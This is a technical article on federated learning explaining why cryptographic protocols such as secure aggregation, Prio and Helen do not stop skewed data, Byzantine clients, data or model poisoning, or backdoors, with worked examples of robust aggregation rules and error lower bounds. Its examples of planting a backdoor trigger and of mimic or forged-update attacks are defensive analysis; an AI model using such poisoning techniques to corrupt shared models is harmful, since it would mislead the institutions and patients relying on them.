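# Internal threats to federated learning that cryptographic security does not stop: skewed data, Byzantine clients and backdoors

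## Federated learning, its internal threats and the cryptography used with it

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Each party, or *client*, keeps its records on its own machine, computes a change that would make the model fit them better, and sends only that change, the *update*, to a *server*. The server combines the updates into a new version of the model and sends it back to the clients. The name and the standard algorithm come from Google. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed training this way on photos and typed text that were too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. *Toward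 provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals have trained shared models on medical records and banks have trained them on fraud cases.

The records stay with the client and nobody else can look at them, so the server cannot check whether they resemble other clients' data, whether the labels are right, or whether someone has tampered with them. McMahan and colleagues saw part of this problem but treated clients that "send corrupted updates" as beyond the scope of their work. Most of the cryptography added since then addresses a different problem, protecting clients' privacy from the server.

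### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) sets out a template for them. The server first selects some clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current model and a training program, run the program on their own data, and report their updates. Once enough clients have reported, the server may drop the rest. It averages the updates it has received, uses the average to change the model, and selects clients for the next round.

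Federated averaging, or *FedAvg*, is the usual way to fill in this template. Client number $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. It starts from the current global model $w_t$, a long list of numbers (the model's parameters after $t$ rounds), splits its examples into batches of size $B$, and for each batch $b$ takes one step of gradient descent:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The loss $\ell(w; b)$ measures how wrong the model's answers are on the batch, its gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The client goes through its data $E$ times, which makes about $E n_k / B$ steps, and ends up with a model $w^k$ of its own. Its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. The server then computes

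$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$. If the federation has $K$ clients and the server samples a fraction $C$ of them, $S_t$ has $CK$ members. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, write the rule in this form, with a general weight for each client; choosing $n_k$ as the weight gives a client with twice the data twice the pull.

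In a small example, three clients hold 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 training examples, and one parameter of the model is 0.50. Their updates for that parameter are +0.02, +0.04 and −0.01. The average, weighted by the number of training examples, is +0.01, so the parameter moves to 0.51. Because the formula doesn't limit the size of an update, the second client could have moved the parameter to 1.50 by reporting +4 instead of +0.04.

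Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks was a bad model when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting every client in a round from the same $w_t$.

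### Many phones or a few institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish *cross-device* federations, made up of phones or other small devices, from *cross-silo* federations, made up of organisations. A typical cross-device system has a million to ten billion devices and selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds. According to Wang and colleagues, typically less than 1% of the devices are available at any moment. A cross-silo federation usually has 2 to 100 clients, which are nearly always online, and most or all of them join every round.

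These numbers largely determine what an attacker can do. Suppose 1,000 of ten million phones are drawn at random in each of 1,000 rounds. Only about one phone in ten ever takes part, and one that does supplies roughly a thousandth of a single average. An attacker would need to control about 100,000 phones to place even ten bad updates in a typical round. By contrast, a hospital in a federation of ten equal members supplies a tenth of the average in every round. It also receives each new version of the model and can adjust its behaviour as training goes on. Avent and colleagues therefore expect that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but could have "enormous impact" among institutions.

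The server can, however, identify and address each institution, so it could in principle detect that the same hospital sends unusual updates week after week. Cross-device systems, by contrast, generally work without client identifiers.

### Ten hospitals and one classifier

Suppose ten hospitals together train a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "clear". Seven are unremarkable, and the eighth is a children's hospital. At the ninth, an export script has swapped the two labels. At the tenth, someone wants the classifier to label any scan with a small mark in one corner "clear", even if it shows pneumonia.

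The children's hospital has done nothing wrong; its data are *non-IID*, or skewed. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". The training goal in FedAvg is to minimise the average loss over all $n$ examples in the federation,

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on client $k$'s own data. If someone had dealt the examples out to the clients at random, every $F_k$ would equal $f$ in expectation. McMahan and colleagues call this the IID case and everything else non-IID, and in the non-IID case $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. A model that gets better on children's chests may get worse on everyone else's.

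Avent and colleagues describe several kinds of skew using the distribution $P_i(x, y)$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ at client $i$. The images may differ between hospitals, because of small ribcages or another make of scanner, even though the same image would get the same diagnosis everywhere. The mix of diagnoses may differ, as at a referral centre where most patients are ill. The same disease may look different from place to place. Radiologists at different hospitals may use different thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia, so that the same image gets different labels. Some hospitals also have far more scans than others. Real federations probably mix all of these kinds of skew, whereas most experiments with artificial skew varied only the mix of labels.

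Different labels for the same image are hard for any defence to handle. A hospital with a stricter definition of pneumonia and a hospital with swapped labels both differ from the rest in the probability of the label $y$ given the scan $x$. The swap is more extreme, but a server that cannot see the scans can tell the two hospitals apart only by the size of the difference.

The swap need not be deliberate. Avent and colleagues list faults such as inverted pixels, accidental labels and low-resolution images scaled up to a higher resolution, and they judge such failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. Theorists usually cover both faults and malice with a single worst-case assumption. A *Byzantine* client, a term from distributed computing, may send anything, whether through a bug, a corrupted transmission or malice. A rule that withstands Byzantine clients therefore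 withstands careless ones too, but it also has to guard against behaviour that may never occur.

In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the training data but runs the prescribed training honestly. For example, a technician might relabel pneumonia scans as "clear" and then train on them as usual. In *model poisoning*, the attacker sends an update that honest training did not produce, such as one an intruder has computed to push the model in a chosen direction. Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because a model poisoner could directly send any update that poisoned data would yield. Avent and colleagues conjecture that it is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal result. They add that many more clients may be open to data poisoning, which is plausible because mislabelling scans requires no access to the training software.

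Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to ruin the model for everyone. The person with the corner mark wants a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, while ordinary accuracy stays normal. The pattern that activates it, called the *trigger*, can be an artefact such as the mark or a feature that occurs naturally. Avent and colleagues describe an attack that makes an image classifier call all green cars birds, which never requires the attacker to alter a photograph. Either kind of poisoning can plant a backdoor.

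Researchers measure a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because a model can score the same with or without one if the test set has no marked scans.

### What the cryptography does, and for whom

An update can reveal the data it was computed from. McMahan and colleagues point out that, for a simple model that works from word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient can show exactly which words a phone's owner has typed. Daly, Eichner and colleagues write in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that a dishonest operator could have studied individual updates in this way in the first generation of systems, up to about 2020. Engineers and cryptographers have several tools against this and related risks. Two of them, trusted hardware and differential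 privacy, are not strictly cryptography but usually accompany it.

| Tool | What it does | Whom it protects against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Reveals to the server only the sum of the clients' updates | Clients against a server that would read individual updates |
| Secure multiparty computation (MPC) | Lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the output | Each party against the other parties |
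| Homomorphic encryption | Allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them | The owner of the data against whoever does the arithmetic, so long as someone else holds the key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else | The verifier against a false statement, and the prover against disclosure |
| Trusted hardware (a trusted execution environment) | Runs a program in a sealed part of a processor and certifies which program is running | Data owners against the machine's operator; on a client's machine, also the server against a client that alters the program |
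| Differential privacy | Adds calibrated noise, so that the result depends very little on any one client's data | Each client against anyone who sees the result |

Secure aggregation is multiparty computation for one function, the sum. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so that the masks cancel in the total. Designers usually assume an *honest-but-curious* server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. The masks also hide bad updates. A server that sees only the sum cannot compare the ten hospitals' updates with one another, and many aggregation rules designed to resist outliers, such as the median, depend on that comparison.

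Differential privacy has an exact definition. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $R$ of possible results,

$$P(A(D) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in R) + \delta$$

whenever the datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ only in that one of them lacks all the records of a single client. Small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean strong privacy. To achieve this the server typically shortens any update above a fixed length before it adds the noise, and the shortening happens to limit a hostile client's pull on the model. It is a real but partial defence. The noise costs accuracy, and the formal protection against poisoning weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned contributions grows.

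Only zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware can check what a client has done. With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show that its hidden update satisfies a public condition, such as a maximum length; this is called *input validation*. Trusted hardware can also certify the whole local computation. Intel's OpenFL system runs the clients' training inside sealed processor enclaves so that the server can confirm which code ran before it accepts an update. Its designers meant this to prevent model poisoning. However, Mondal, More and colleagues (2021) write that *FLATEE*, their design for training across trusted hardware, handles malicious parties but does not natively solve data poisoning, for which they offer only a preliminary approach.

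Google's newest system moves the client's training computation to the server. Daly and colleagues (2026) report that phones taking part in Gboard training now upload encrypted training examples, and that trusted hardware on the server runs a training program that outsiders can inspect. This no longer fits the older definition of federated learning, under which raw data never leave the device. An attacker who controls a phone in this system has no gradient to forge but can still upload fake text.

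Suppose that all of this works perfectly, so that no mask leaks, no false proof passes, and the hardware runs exactly the program it certifies. The ten hospitals' server has then verified that every client carried out the prescribed training on some dataset and that the sum is correct. Which threats would remain: the children's hospital with its unusual patients, the swapped labels, the hostile update or the mark in the corner?

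## What cryptographic security definitions guarantee and what they leave to the client

The children's hospital, the swapped labels and the mark in the corner would all remain. So would the hostile update, in any form that training on some dataset could produce. These are limits of the security guarantee rather than flaws in the cryptography, because cryptographers define a secure protocol so that a false input does not count as an attack.

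### An imaginary trusted party

*Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) lists requirements for secure multiparty computation but does not accept the list as a definition of security, because it may have gaps and because different applications need different things. A leading example in the survey is a group of hospitals that want to analyse patient records jointly but are not allowed to pool them. Under the listed requirements, each hospital should learn only its own output, and that output should be correct. Corrupted parties should have to choose their inputs without knowing anyone else's. They should not be able to block the result, or to take it and leave the honest parties with nothing.

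The standard definition is based on an imagined *ideal world* with a trusted party that nobody can bribe or hack. Every hospital privately sends its update to this party, which adds up the updates and sends back the total. Every requirement on the list then holds automatically. Each hospital learns only the total because it receives nothing else, and the total is correct because the trusted party computes it. Nobody can tailor an input to the others' inputs because the party collects them all before it sends any answer. An attacker who controls some of the hospitals can choose only what those hospitals send.

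In the *real world* there is no trusted party, so the hospitals exchange encrypted or masked messages. Their protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm against it than is possible in the ideal world. To prove this, cryptographers show how to turn any real attacker into an ideal one, the *simulator*, that achieves the same effect using only the trusted party.

### Why a false input is not a breach

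The strength of the result depends on what corrupted parties may do. *Semi-honest* is another word for honest-but-curious. *Malicious* parties may deviate in any way they like. Lindell and Pinkas describe the ideal world for the malicious case with two parties, one of them under the attacker's control:

1. The parties start with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$.
2. The honest party sends its input to the trusted party. The corrupted party may send its own input, some other input of the same length, or a message that aborts the run. Call what the trusted party receives $w_1$ and $w_2$.
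3. The trusted party computes the outputs $f_1(w_1, w_2)$ and $f_2(w_1, w_2)$ and gives the corrupted party its output first.
4. The attacker decides whether the honest party receives its output or an abort message.
5. The honest party outputs what it received. The attacker outputs anything it can compute from what it has seen.

Steps 2 and 4 give the attacker liberties that no two-party protocol can take away, so the definition builds them into the ideal world. A protocol $\pi$ for the function $f$ is then secure if for every efficient real attacker $A$ there is an efficient simulator $S$ such that

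$$\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S}(x_1, x_2) \;\overset{c}{\equiv}\; \mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A}(x_1, x_2)$$

for all inputs. Each side stands for a pair of random results, the honest party's output and the attacker's. The sign between them means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two pairs apart, except with a probability that shrinks towards zero very fast as the keys get longer.

A corrupted hospital can hold the honest update $x$ but follow every step of the protocol with a different update $w$. The simulator only has to send $w$ to the trusted party. The other hospitals then receive the same total in both worlds, so the two sides of the formula match and the protocol is secure. Lindell and Pinkas write that the attacker can only stop the protocol early or choose its input freely, and they call the second "arguably, a legitimate strategy".

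Cryptographic security definitions leave each participant free to choose its own input, which is right for an election, one of their examples. A secure voting protocol should stop a coalition from influencing the outcome except by casting its own votes, and there is no such thing as a false vote. But unlike a ballot, which has a fixed weight and which the voter can't be mistaken about, a model update has no natural limit on its size and can come from a hospital that is wrong about its own scans.

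A stricter security definition would not help. A party that holds $x$ but behaves as though it held $w$ sends the same messages as an honest party holding $w$. The protocol has to work for that honest party, so no check on the messages alone can distinguish the two parties. Detecting the substitution would require outside evidence, such as a second radiologist's reading of the scans.

In this literature, "honest" therefore means only that a party follows the protocol. The children's hospital is honest, and so is the hospital whose export script swapped the labels. The technician who relabels scans and then runs the prescribed software also looks honest from the messages.

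The same caution applies to the number of corrupted parties that a protocol withstands. Lindell and Pinkas list classic results showing that parties can compute any function securely, even against malicious behaviour. Among ten hospitals, general protocols can cope with up to three corrupted ones, or up to four if the hospitals have a broadcast channel. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they can cope with nine if the hospitals give up the guarantee that everybody gets a result. With nine corrupted, the protocol still protects the tenth hospital's data and the arithmetic, but it does not prevent poisoning, because the corrupted hospitals supply nine of the ten inputs.

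The requirement that corrupted parties choose their inputs independently of honest parties' inputs also gives little protection, because it covers only a single run of the protocol. Training takes hundreds of runs, and between runs every client receives the new model, which depends on everyone's earlier updates. An attacker can fit its next update to that model without breaching the security of any round.

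### Choosing what to compute

Lindell and Pinkas stress that secure computation covers how to compute a function, not whether anyone should compute it. Their warning concerns privacy. If two people securely compute the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's salary from the result. The warning also applies to poisoning, because if one bad input can ruin an average, a secure protocol will correctly compute the ruined average.

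They also give an example in which the harm comes from an input. An online shop wants to show each customer a personal catalogue based on their purchase history. In a secure computation, the customer would supply the history and the shop the algorithm, and the shop would learn nothing about the customer. But the algorithm could raise prices for people who never compare offers, and nobody would notice because it is the shop's private input. They propose making the algorithm public so that customers can inspect it before agreeing to take part. Federated learning can do the same with the training program, which all clients can know, but not with the data, because the purpose of the arrangement is to keep the data private.

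Anyone planning a federation can use the ideal world to identify the problems that cryptography will not remove. These are the problems that would remain if all ten hospitals handed their updates to an incorruptible statistician who ran FedAvg. The hospitals could, however, choose to compute something other than an average. Lindell and Pinkas, for instance, describe an efficient protocol for computing the median of two parties' private lists.

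### Secure aggregation with three clients

The best-known protocol in federated learning computes only a sum. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed it for phones that drop in and out of the network. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) depicts the protocol as a virtual, incorruptible third party between the phones and the server, which is the ideal world where the function computed is addition.

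All arithmetic is modulo some number $R$, so that a total of $R$ or more wraps round to zero, as on a clock. Write $r_{uv}$ for the random mask that clients $u < v$ share; the client with the lower number adds it and the other subtracts it. Client $u$ with update $x_u$ therefore sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} r_{uv} - \sum_{v < u} r_{vu} \pmod{R}$$

Take $R = 100$ and three clients whose true updates are 2, 3 and 4. Client 3 submits 40 instead of 4. The masks are $r_{12} = 17$, $r_{13} = 58$ and $r_{23} = 31$.

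| Client | True update | Submitted update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | +17 +58 | 77 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −17 +31 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | −58 −31 | 51 |
| Sum (mod 100) | 9 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The three messages add up to 145, which is 45 modulo 100. This is the correct sum of the clients' submissions, and the server has learned nothing about any single update, but the average is 15 when it should have been 3.

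The server cannot tell which client changed the total. If client 3 had been truthful, its message would have been 15, which looks just as random as 51. The three messages would also have been the same if client 1 had submitted 40, client 2 had submitted 3, client 3 had submitted 2, and $r_{13}$ had been 20. Clients 1 and 2 could identify client 3 as the source by sharing their updates with each other and subtracting them from 45, but they would then give up the privacy that the protocol was meant to provide. The size of the total might suggest that something is wrong, but the server can only discard the whole round, including the honest updates.

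Client 3 can shift the sum to any value without breaking the masking rules, because every number from 0 to 99 is allowed and is the correctly masked form of exactly one update. Using wrong masks is therefore equivalent to submitting a different input, which a client can also do in the ideal world.

Bonawitz and colleagues wanted each client to be anonymous within the group. In their keyboard example, the server may learn that at least one of the selected users typed a certain word, but not which one. The same anonymity keeps the server from identifying the client that sent 40.

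The rest of the protocol handles clients that disconnect. Suppose client 2 agrees on its masks and then loses its connection. The server receives 77 and 51, which add up to 28 modulo 100, but this sum is meaningless because $r_{12}$ and $r_{23}$ no longer cancel. To prepare for this, every client splits the secret that generates its masks into shares and gives them to the other clients. If enough clients remain, they can together reconstruct client 2's masks. The server then removes these masks and gets 42, the sum of 2 and 40. A second, private mask on each update keeps the server from exposing a client's update by falsely claiming that the client disconnected. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, the protocol needs 1.73 times the communication of sending the updates openly. A stronger version with one more round protects the clients' privacy even from a server that doesn't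 follow the protocol. Both versions limit the information that reaches the server, but not the values that clients can submit.

### Range checks

An obvious remedy for the 40 is to require every update to lie between, say, 0 and 7. The server can't check this directly because it sees only masked numbers. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) solved this problem for statistics that companies collect from phones, cars and browsers.

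Prio replaces the single server with a few servers that different organisations might run. A client splits its number into random shares, one per server, that add up to the number modulo a prime. With two servers and the prime 101, a client could split 4 into 57 and 48. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and the servers then combine their totals. As long as one server keeps its shares secret, no one learns an individual value. In this simple form, one client can corrupt the result by submitting 40 instead of 4, because each server's share looks random either way.

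Prio therefore requires a proof with every submission. The servers agree in advance on a public test, $\mathrm{Valid}(x)$, and accept only inputs that pass. For the range from 0 to 7 the client could submit three binary digits $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, which stand for the number $b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2$, and the test would require

$$b_j (b_j - 1) = 0 \quad \text{for } j = 0, 1, 2$$

Modulo a prime, only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Modulo 100, the value 25 would also pass, because 25 × 24 is 600, a multiple of 100. A client that tried to submit 40 by setting $b_2 = 10$ would fail the test, because 10 × 9 is 90, which is not 0.

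To let the servers check these products without seeing the digits, the client encodes the left-hand and right-hand factors of all the multiplications in two polynomials, $f$ and $g$, and sends the servers shares of the product polynomial $h = f \cdot g$. The servers then test whether $f(r) \cdot g(r) = h(r)$ at a random point $r$. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false proof almost never passes if $r$ is chosen from a large enough range. With five servers spread around the world, Prio ran 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy. Conventional zero-knowledge proofs made the servers 267 times slower.

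The check now rejects the false update of 40, but client 3 can still submit 7 instead of 4. The sum is then 12 and the average 4 instead of 3. The check has reduced the error in the average from 12 to 1, but it can't detect a false value within the permitted range. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge this limit. In their example, a car can't report a speed of 100,000 km/h if the permitted range ends at 200, but a faulty car can always report a wrong speed within the range.

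Engineers have since turned the idea into a common specification, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), a draft from a cryptography group in the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF). The IRTF is the research counterpart of the body that standardises internet protocols. Version 22 came out on 14 August 2026, and a steering group poll on it opened on 18 October. Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who guided the draft through review, summarised its aim as verifying that data are correct "in a specified sense".

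A measurement is valid if it has the specified form. In their draft, Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) give a number between 1 and 10 as an example of a valid measurement and a number above 10 as an invalid one. Other variants of the test accept a list of yes-or-no answers only if it has no more than a set number of yeses. Formally, an attacker who controls some clients must not be able to change the result except by adding valid measurements from some of those clients to the aggregate of the honest clients' measurements. This is the ideal world again, with a check on inputs added. For the tests most exposed to attack, the draft recommends parameters that give a malformed input a chance of about one in $2^{128}$ of passing, but a false measurement in the correct form always passes.

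The guarantee also depends on the servers. Prio protects privacy if at least one server is honest, but its result is trustworthy only if all of them are. Barnes and colleagues warn that a single malicious server can alter the aggregate without detection. They also leave the application to prevent one attacker from posing as many clients, each of which could submit false data that passes the validity checks.

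A narrower range further limits how far a dishonest client can lie, but it may also exclude an honest client whose data are unusual. If the children's hospital's true update were 9, the range from 0 to 7 would reject it. Designers of systems that check whole model updates face the same trade-off, usually when setting a limit on the update's length.

### Updates that follow from committed data

Secure aggregation and Prio accept whatever number the client supplies as input. A stricter design can make the client's dataset the input and include the training in the function that the parties compute. Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) built *Helen*, a system of this kind for linear models, to help banks detect money laundering together and to help a healthcare provider predict flu outbreaks from the data of seven medical organisations. The banks said they were not comfortable relying on their competitors'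 good behaviour, so Helen stays secure when all parties except one are malicious.

Party $i$ holds a table of features $X_i$, with one row per record, and a column of labels $y_i$. Before training starts it computes two summaries,

$$A_i = (X_i^{\top} X_i + \rho I)^{-1} \quad \text{and} \quad b_i = X_i^{\top} y_i$$

where $\rho$ is a public constant and $I$ the identity matrix. The party encrypts the summaries, sends them to everyone, and proves in zero knowledge that it knows their contents and that they have the required form. This commits it to its data. In every later step it must prove that it carried out its share of the computation correctly on the same summaries. A party that switches datasets halfway, or tries to slip in a copy of another party's data, will almost certainly be caught. The summaries grow with the number of features and not with the number of records, which keeps the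 cryptography affordable. For four parties with 100,000 records each and 90 features, Helen trained a model in under three hours, where Zheng and colleagues estimated three months for a standard method inside a general-purpose protocol.

If the labels are 0 and 1, the hospital with the swapped labels joins with a file that contains $1 - y$ wherever it should contain $y$. The hospital computes $X^{\top}(1 - y)$, encrypts the result and proves that it has the right form. The proof is valid because the formula holds for the data in the file. Every later proof is also valid, and Helen trains on the wrong labels from start to finish.

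Zheng and colleagues put poisoning outside the scope of their system. They argue that the parties must be free to choose their own data, $X_i$ and $y_i$, and that a multiparty protocol generally cannot verify that these data are true. They suggest extra constraints before, during and after training as a partial remedy.

Helen changes which attacks count as breaches. When a protocol computes only a sum, each client's input is its update, so forging an update counts as choosing an input, not as a breach. Helen's protocol also covers training, so a forged update is a breach that the proofs expose, but a forged dataset is still a choice of input. Helen therefore rules out model poisoning but not data poisoning. If every X-ray machine signed its images and the protocol checked the signatures, a hospital could no longer invent scans, but it could still leave out scans it disliked. The signatures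 also would not cover the diagnoses, which come from radiologists.

The table sets out these guarantees from the weakest to the strongest. Each row assumes that the guarantees above it hold as well.

| What the cryptography establishes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The input is hidden | Secure aggregation (Bonawitz and colleagues) | Client 3 can submit 40, and the server cannot trace it |
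| The sum is correct | Multiparty computation against malicious parties (Lindell and Pinkas) | The sum correctly includes the 40 |
| The input lies in a permitted range | Prio; the IRTF draft | Client 3 can submit 7 instead of 4 |
| The update follows from committed data | Helen, for linear models | A hospital can commit to swapped labels, marked scans or an unusual set of patients |

None of the checks in the table establishes that the data are true or representative. Even an honest client can have unrepresentative data. The children's hospital could pass every check with accurate records and still pull the model away from what the other nine hospitals need.

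### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers on cryptography and machine learning use "robust" to describe different properties of aggregation. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call a system robust if malicious clients can affect the output only by misreporting their own values. Bonawitz and colleagues call a protocol robust if it still delivers a sum when clients drop out. In machine learning and statistics, a rule is robust if its result stays close to the right answer even when a minority of the inputs are badly wrong.

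Cryptographic robustness is a property of the protocol, while statistical robustness is a property of the function it computes, so either can hold without the other. A cryptographically robust protocol that averages 2, 3 and 40 gives 15, which is useless as an estimate. The median, 3, is statistically robust, but if a single server sees the numbers and computes it, nothing stops that server from announcing 12. Prio, which is robust in the cryptographic sense, can also fit a straight line to clients' data by least squares, a standard example in statistics of a method that is *not* robust. Least squares squares the errors, so one distant point can tilt the whole line. Barnes and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling their property *verifiability*, and they note that earlier work called it robustness.

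A federation can aim for both properties by computing a median, or another outlier-resistant rule, inside a secure protocol. Three clients that computed the median this way would get 3 and keep their updates private. They would also get 3 if client 3 were the children's hospital and had honestly reported 40.

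## Theory of averaging, robust aggregation and skewed data

The median is one of several *robust aggregation* rules that can replace the average in FedAvg. These rules work well when honest clients send similar updates, but when honest clients differ, no rule can reliably tell an unusual client from a malicious one. Theorists have calculated the minimum error this causes for any method.

### Why one client can control an average

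Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can force any weighted average to any value. Let the server combine the updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by the rule

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i x_i$$

with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. FedAvg is a rule of this kind. Suppose client $n$ wants the result to be $U$. It sends

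$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i x_i\right)$$

Substituting this into the rule gives $F = U$, which completes the proof. For example, if all three weights are one third and two clients send 2 and 3, the third client can make the average 100 by sending 300 − 5 = 295.

The attacker in this proof knows the other updates. A client that cannot see them, for instance because secure aggregation masks them, could still send 300 and get 101.7, which is close enough for most purposes. But the proof fails if the server limits the length of updates, because the $x_n$ that the attacker needs may be too long.

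A natural repair is to pick the submitted update closest to all the others, measured by the sum of squared distances. Blanchard and colleagues show that this tolerates one malicious client but not two. Suppose four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two attackers send 100 and 22. The average of all six is 22, and the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks 22. The attacker who sent 100 moved the average away from the honest clients, and the other sent an update equal to that average.

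### Four robust rules

Let $q$ be the number of Byzantine clients that the server wants to withstand. Four rules appear in most of the literature:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The *trimmed mean* also treats each parameter separately. It drops the $q$ largest and the $q$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n - 2q$.
- The *geometric median* is the point $y$ with the smallest total distance $\sum_i \lVert y - x_i \rVert$ to the updates. The distances are not squared, so a remote update counts for less than it does in an average.
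- *Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n - q - 2$ nearest neighbours. It returns the update with the lowest score. Remote updates no longer count, so attackers cannot use them to move the centre.

Suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, which average 4, and two attackers send 40 and 50. Here $n = 7$ and $q = 2$, so Krum uses three neighbours.

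| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 / 7 | 15.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle of the seven numbers | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | (3 + 5 + 9) / 3 | 5.7 |
| Geometric median | Equals the ordinary median for single numbers | 5 |
| Krum | The update 3 has the lowest score, 1² + 2² + 2² = 9 | 3 |

All four robust rules give results within 2 of the honest average. If the attackers sent 4,000 and 5,000 instead, the mean would rise to almost 1,300 and the four robust results would stay the same.

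Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if $2q + 2 < n$ and two further conditions hold. The honest updates must be independent draws from one common distribution, centred on the true gradient. The gradient must also be long compared with the typical distance between it and an honest update. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, their formula requires it to be more than six times as long. Larger batches help by reducing the sampling noise in clients' updates, but the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out a gap in the proof, which treats the update Krum selects as fixed in advance even though the selection depends on the data. Later proofs used other methods to close the gap.

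### Skew without an attacker

The assumption of a common distribution matters more than the gap. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which roughly half the clients hold the value −1 and the others +1. The true average is close to 0, but the medians and Krum all return −1 or +1, depending on which group has one more member, even though every client is honest. Larger batches do not help, because the differences come from the clients' data, not from sampling noise.

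The coordinate-wise median can fail even more completely when the model has several parameters. If three clients each hold examples of a different disease, their updates might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every parameter is then 0, so the model doesn't change, even though every client reported a change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean, and Krum returns one client's update and discards the other two.

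An attacker can exploit such differences without sending anything abnormal. In the *mimic* attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original, and the copied client's data gain weight while the other clients' data lose it.

### Eight zeros and two tens

There is a limit to how much a better aggregation rule can reduce these failures. Suppose a server receives ten updates, eight of 0 and two of 10. If the two tens are malicious, the right answer is 0, the average of the honest clients. If everyone is honest and the tens come from two hospitals with unusual patients, the right answer is 2. The rule must give the same result in both cases because it receives the same ten numbers. The best compromise is 1, which is off by 1 either way, since any lower result is further from 2 and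 any higher result is further from 0.

All four robust rules return 0 here, which is correct if the clients that sent 10 are malicious but off by 2 if those clients are honest. The plain mean is off by 2 in the first case and correct in the second.

To get a general formula, let a fraction $\delta$ of the clients send $h$ and the others 0. The two candidate answers are 0 and $\delta h$, so some case has an error of at least $\delta h / 2$. The spread of the updates if everyone is honest, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)h^2$. This is at most $\delta h^2$, and therefore

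$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2 h^2}{4} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta \zeta^2}{4}$$

In the example $\delta = 0.2$ and $\zeta^2 = 16$. The formula gives 0.8, and the actual squared error is 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues extend this argument from one round to the whole of training. Write $F_k(w)$ for client $k$'s loss, as before, and $F_H(w)$ for the average loss over the honest clients only. Suppose that the honest gradients differ from their average by at most $\zeta^2$ at every $w$, in the sense just defined. Then for any training algorithm there is a set of clients, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them honest, for which the final model $\hat{w}$ satisfies

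$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla F_H(\hat{w}) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. At a minimum of $F_H$ the gradient would be zero. To match the example, let eight clients have the loss $w^2/2$ and two have $w^2/2 - 10w$. The best model is $w = 0$ if the two are malicious and $w = 2$ if all ten are honest, and no amount of further training tells the server which.

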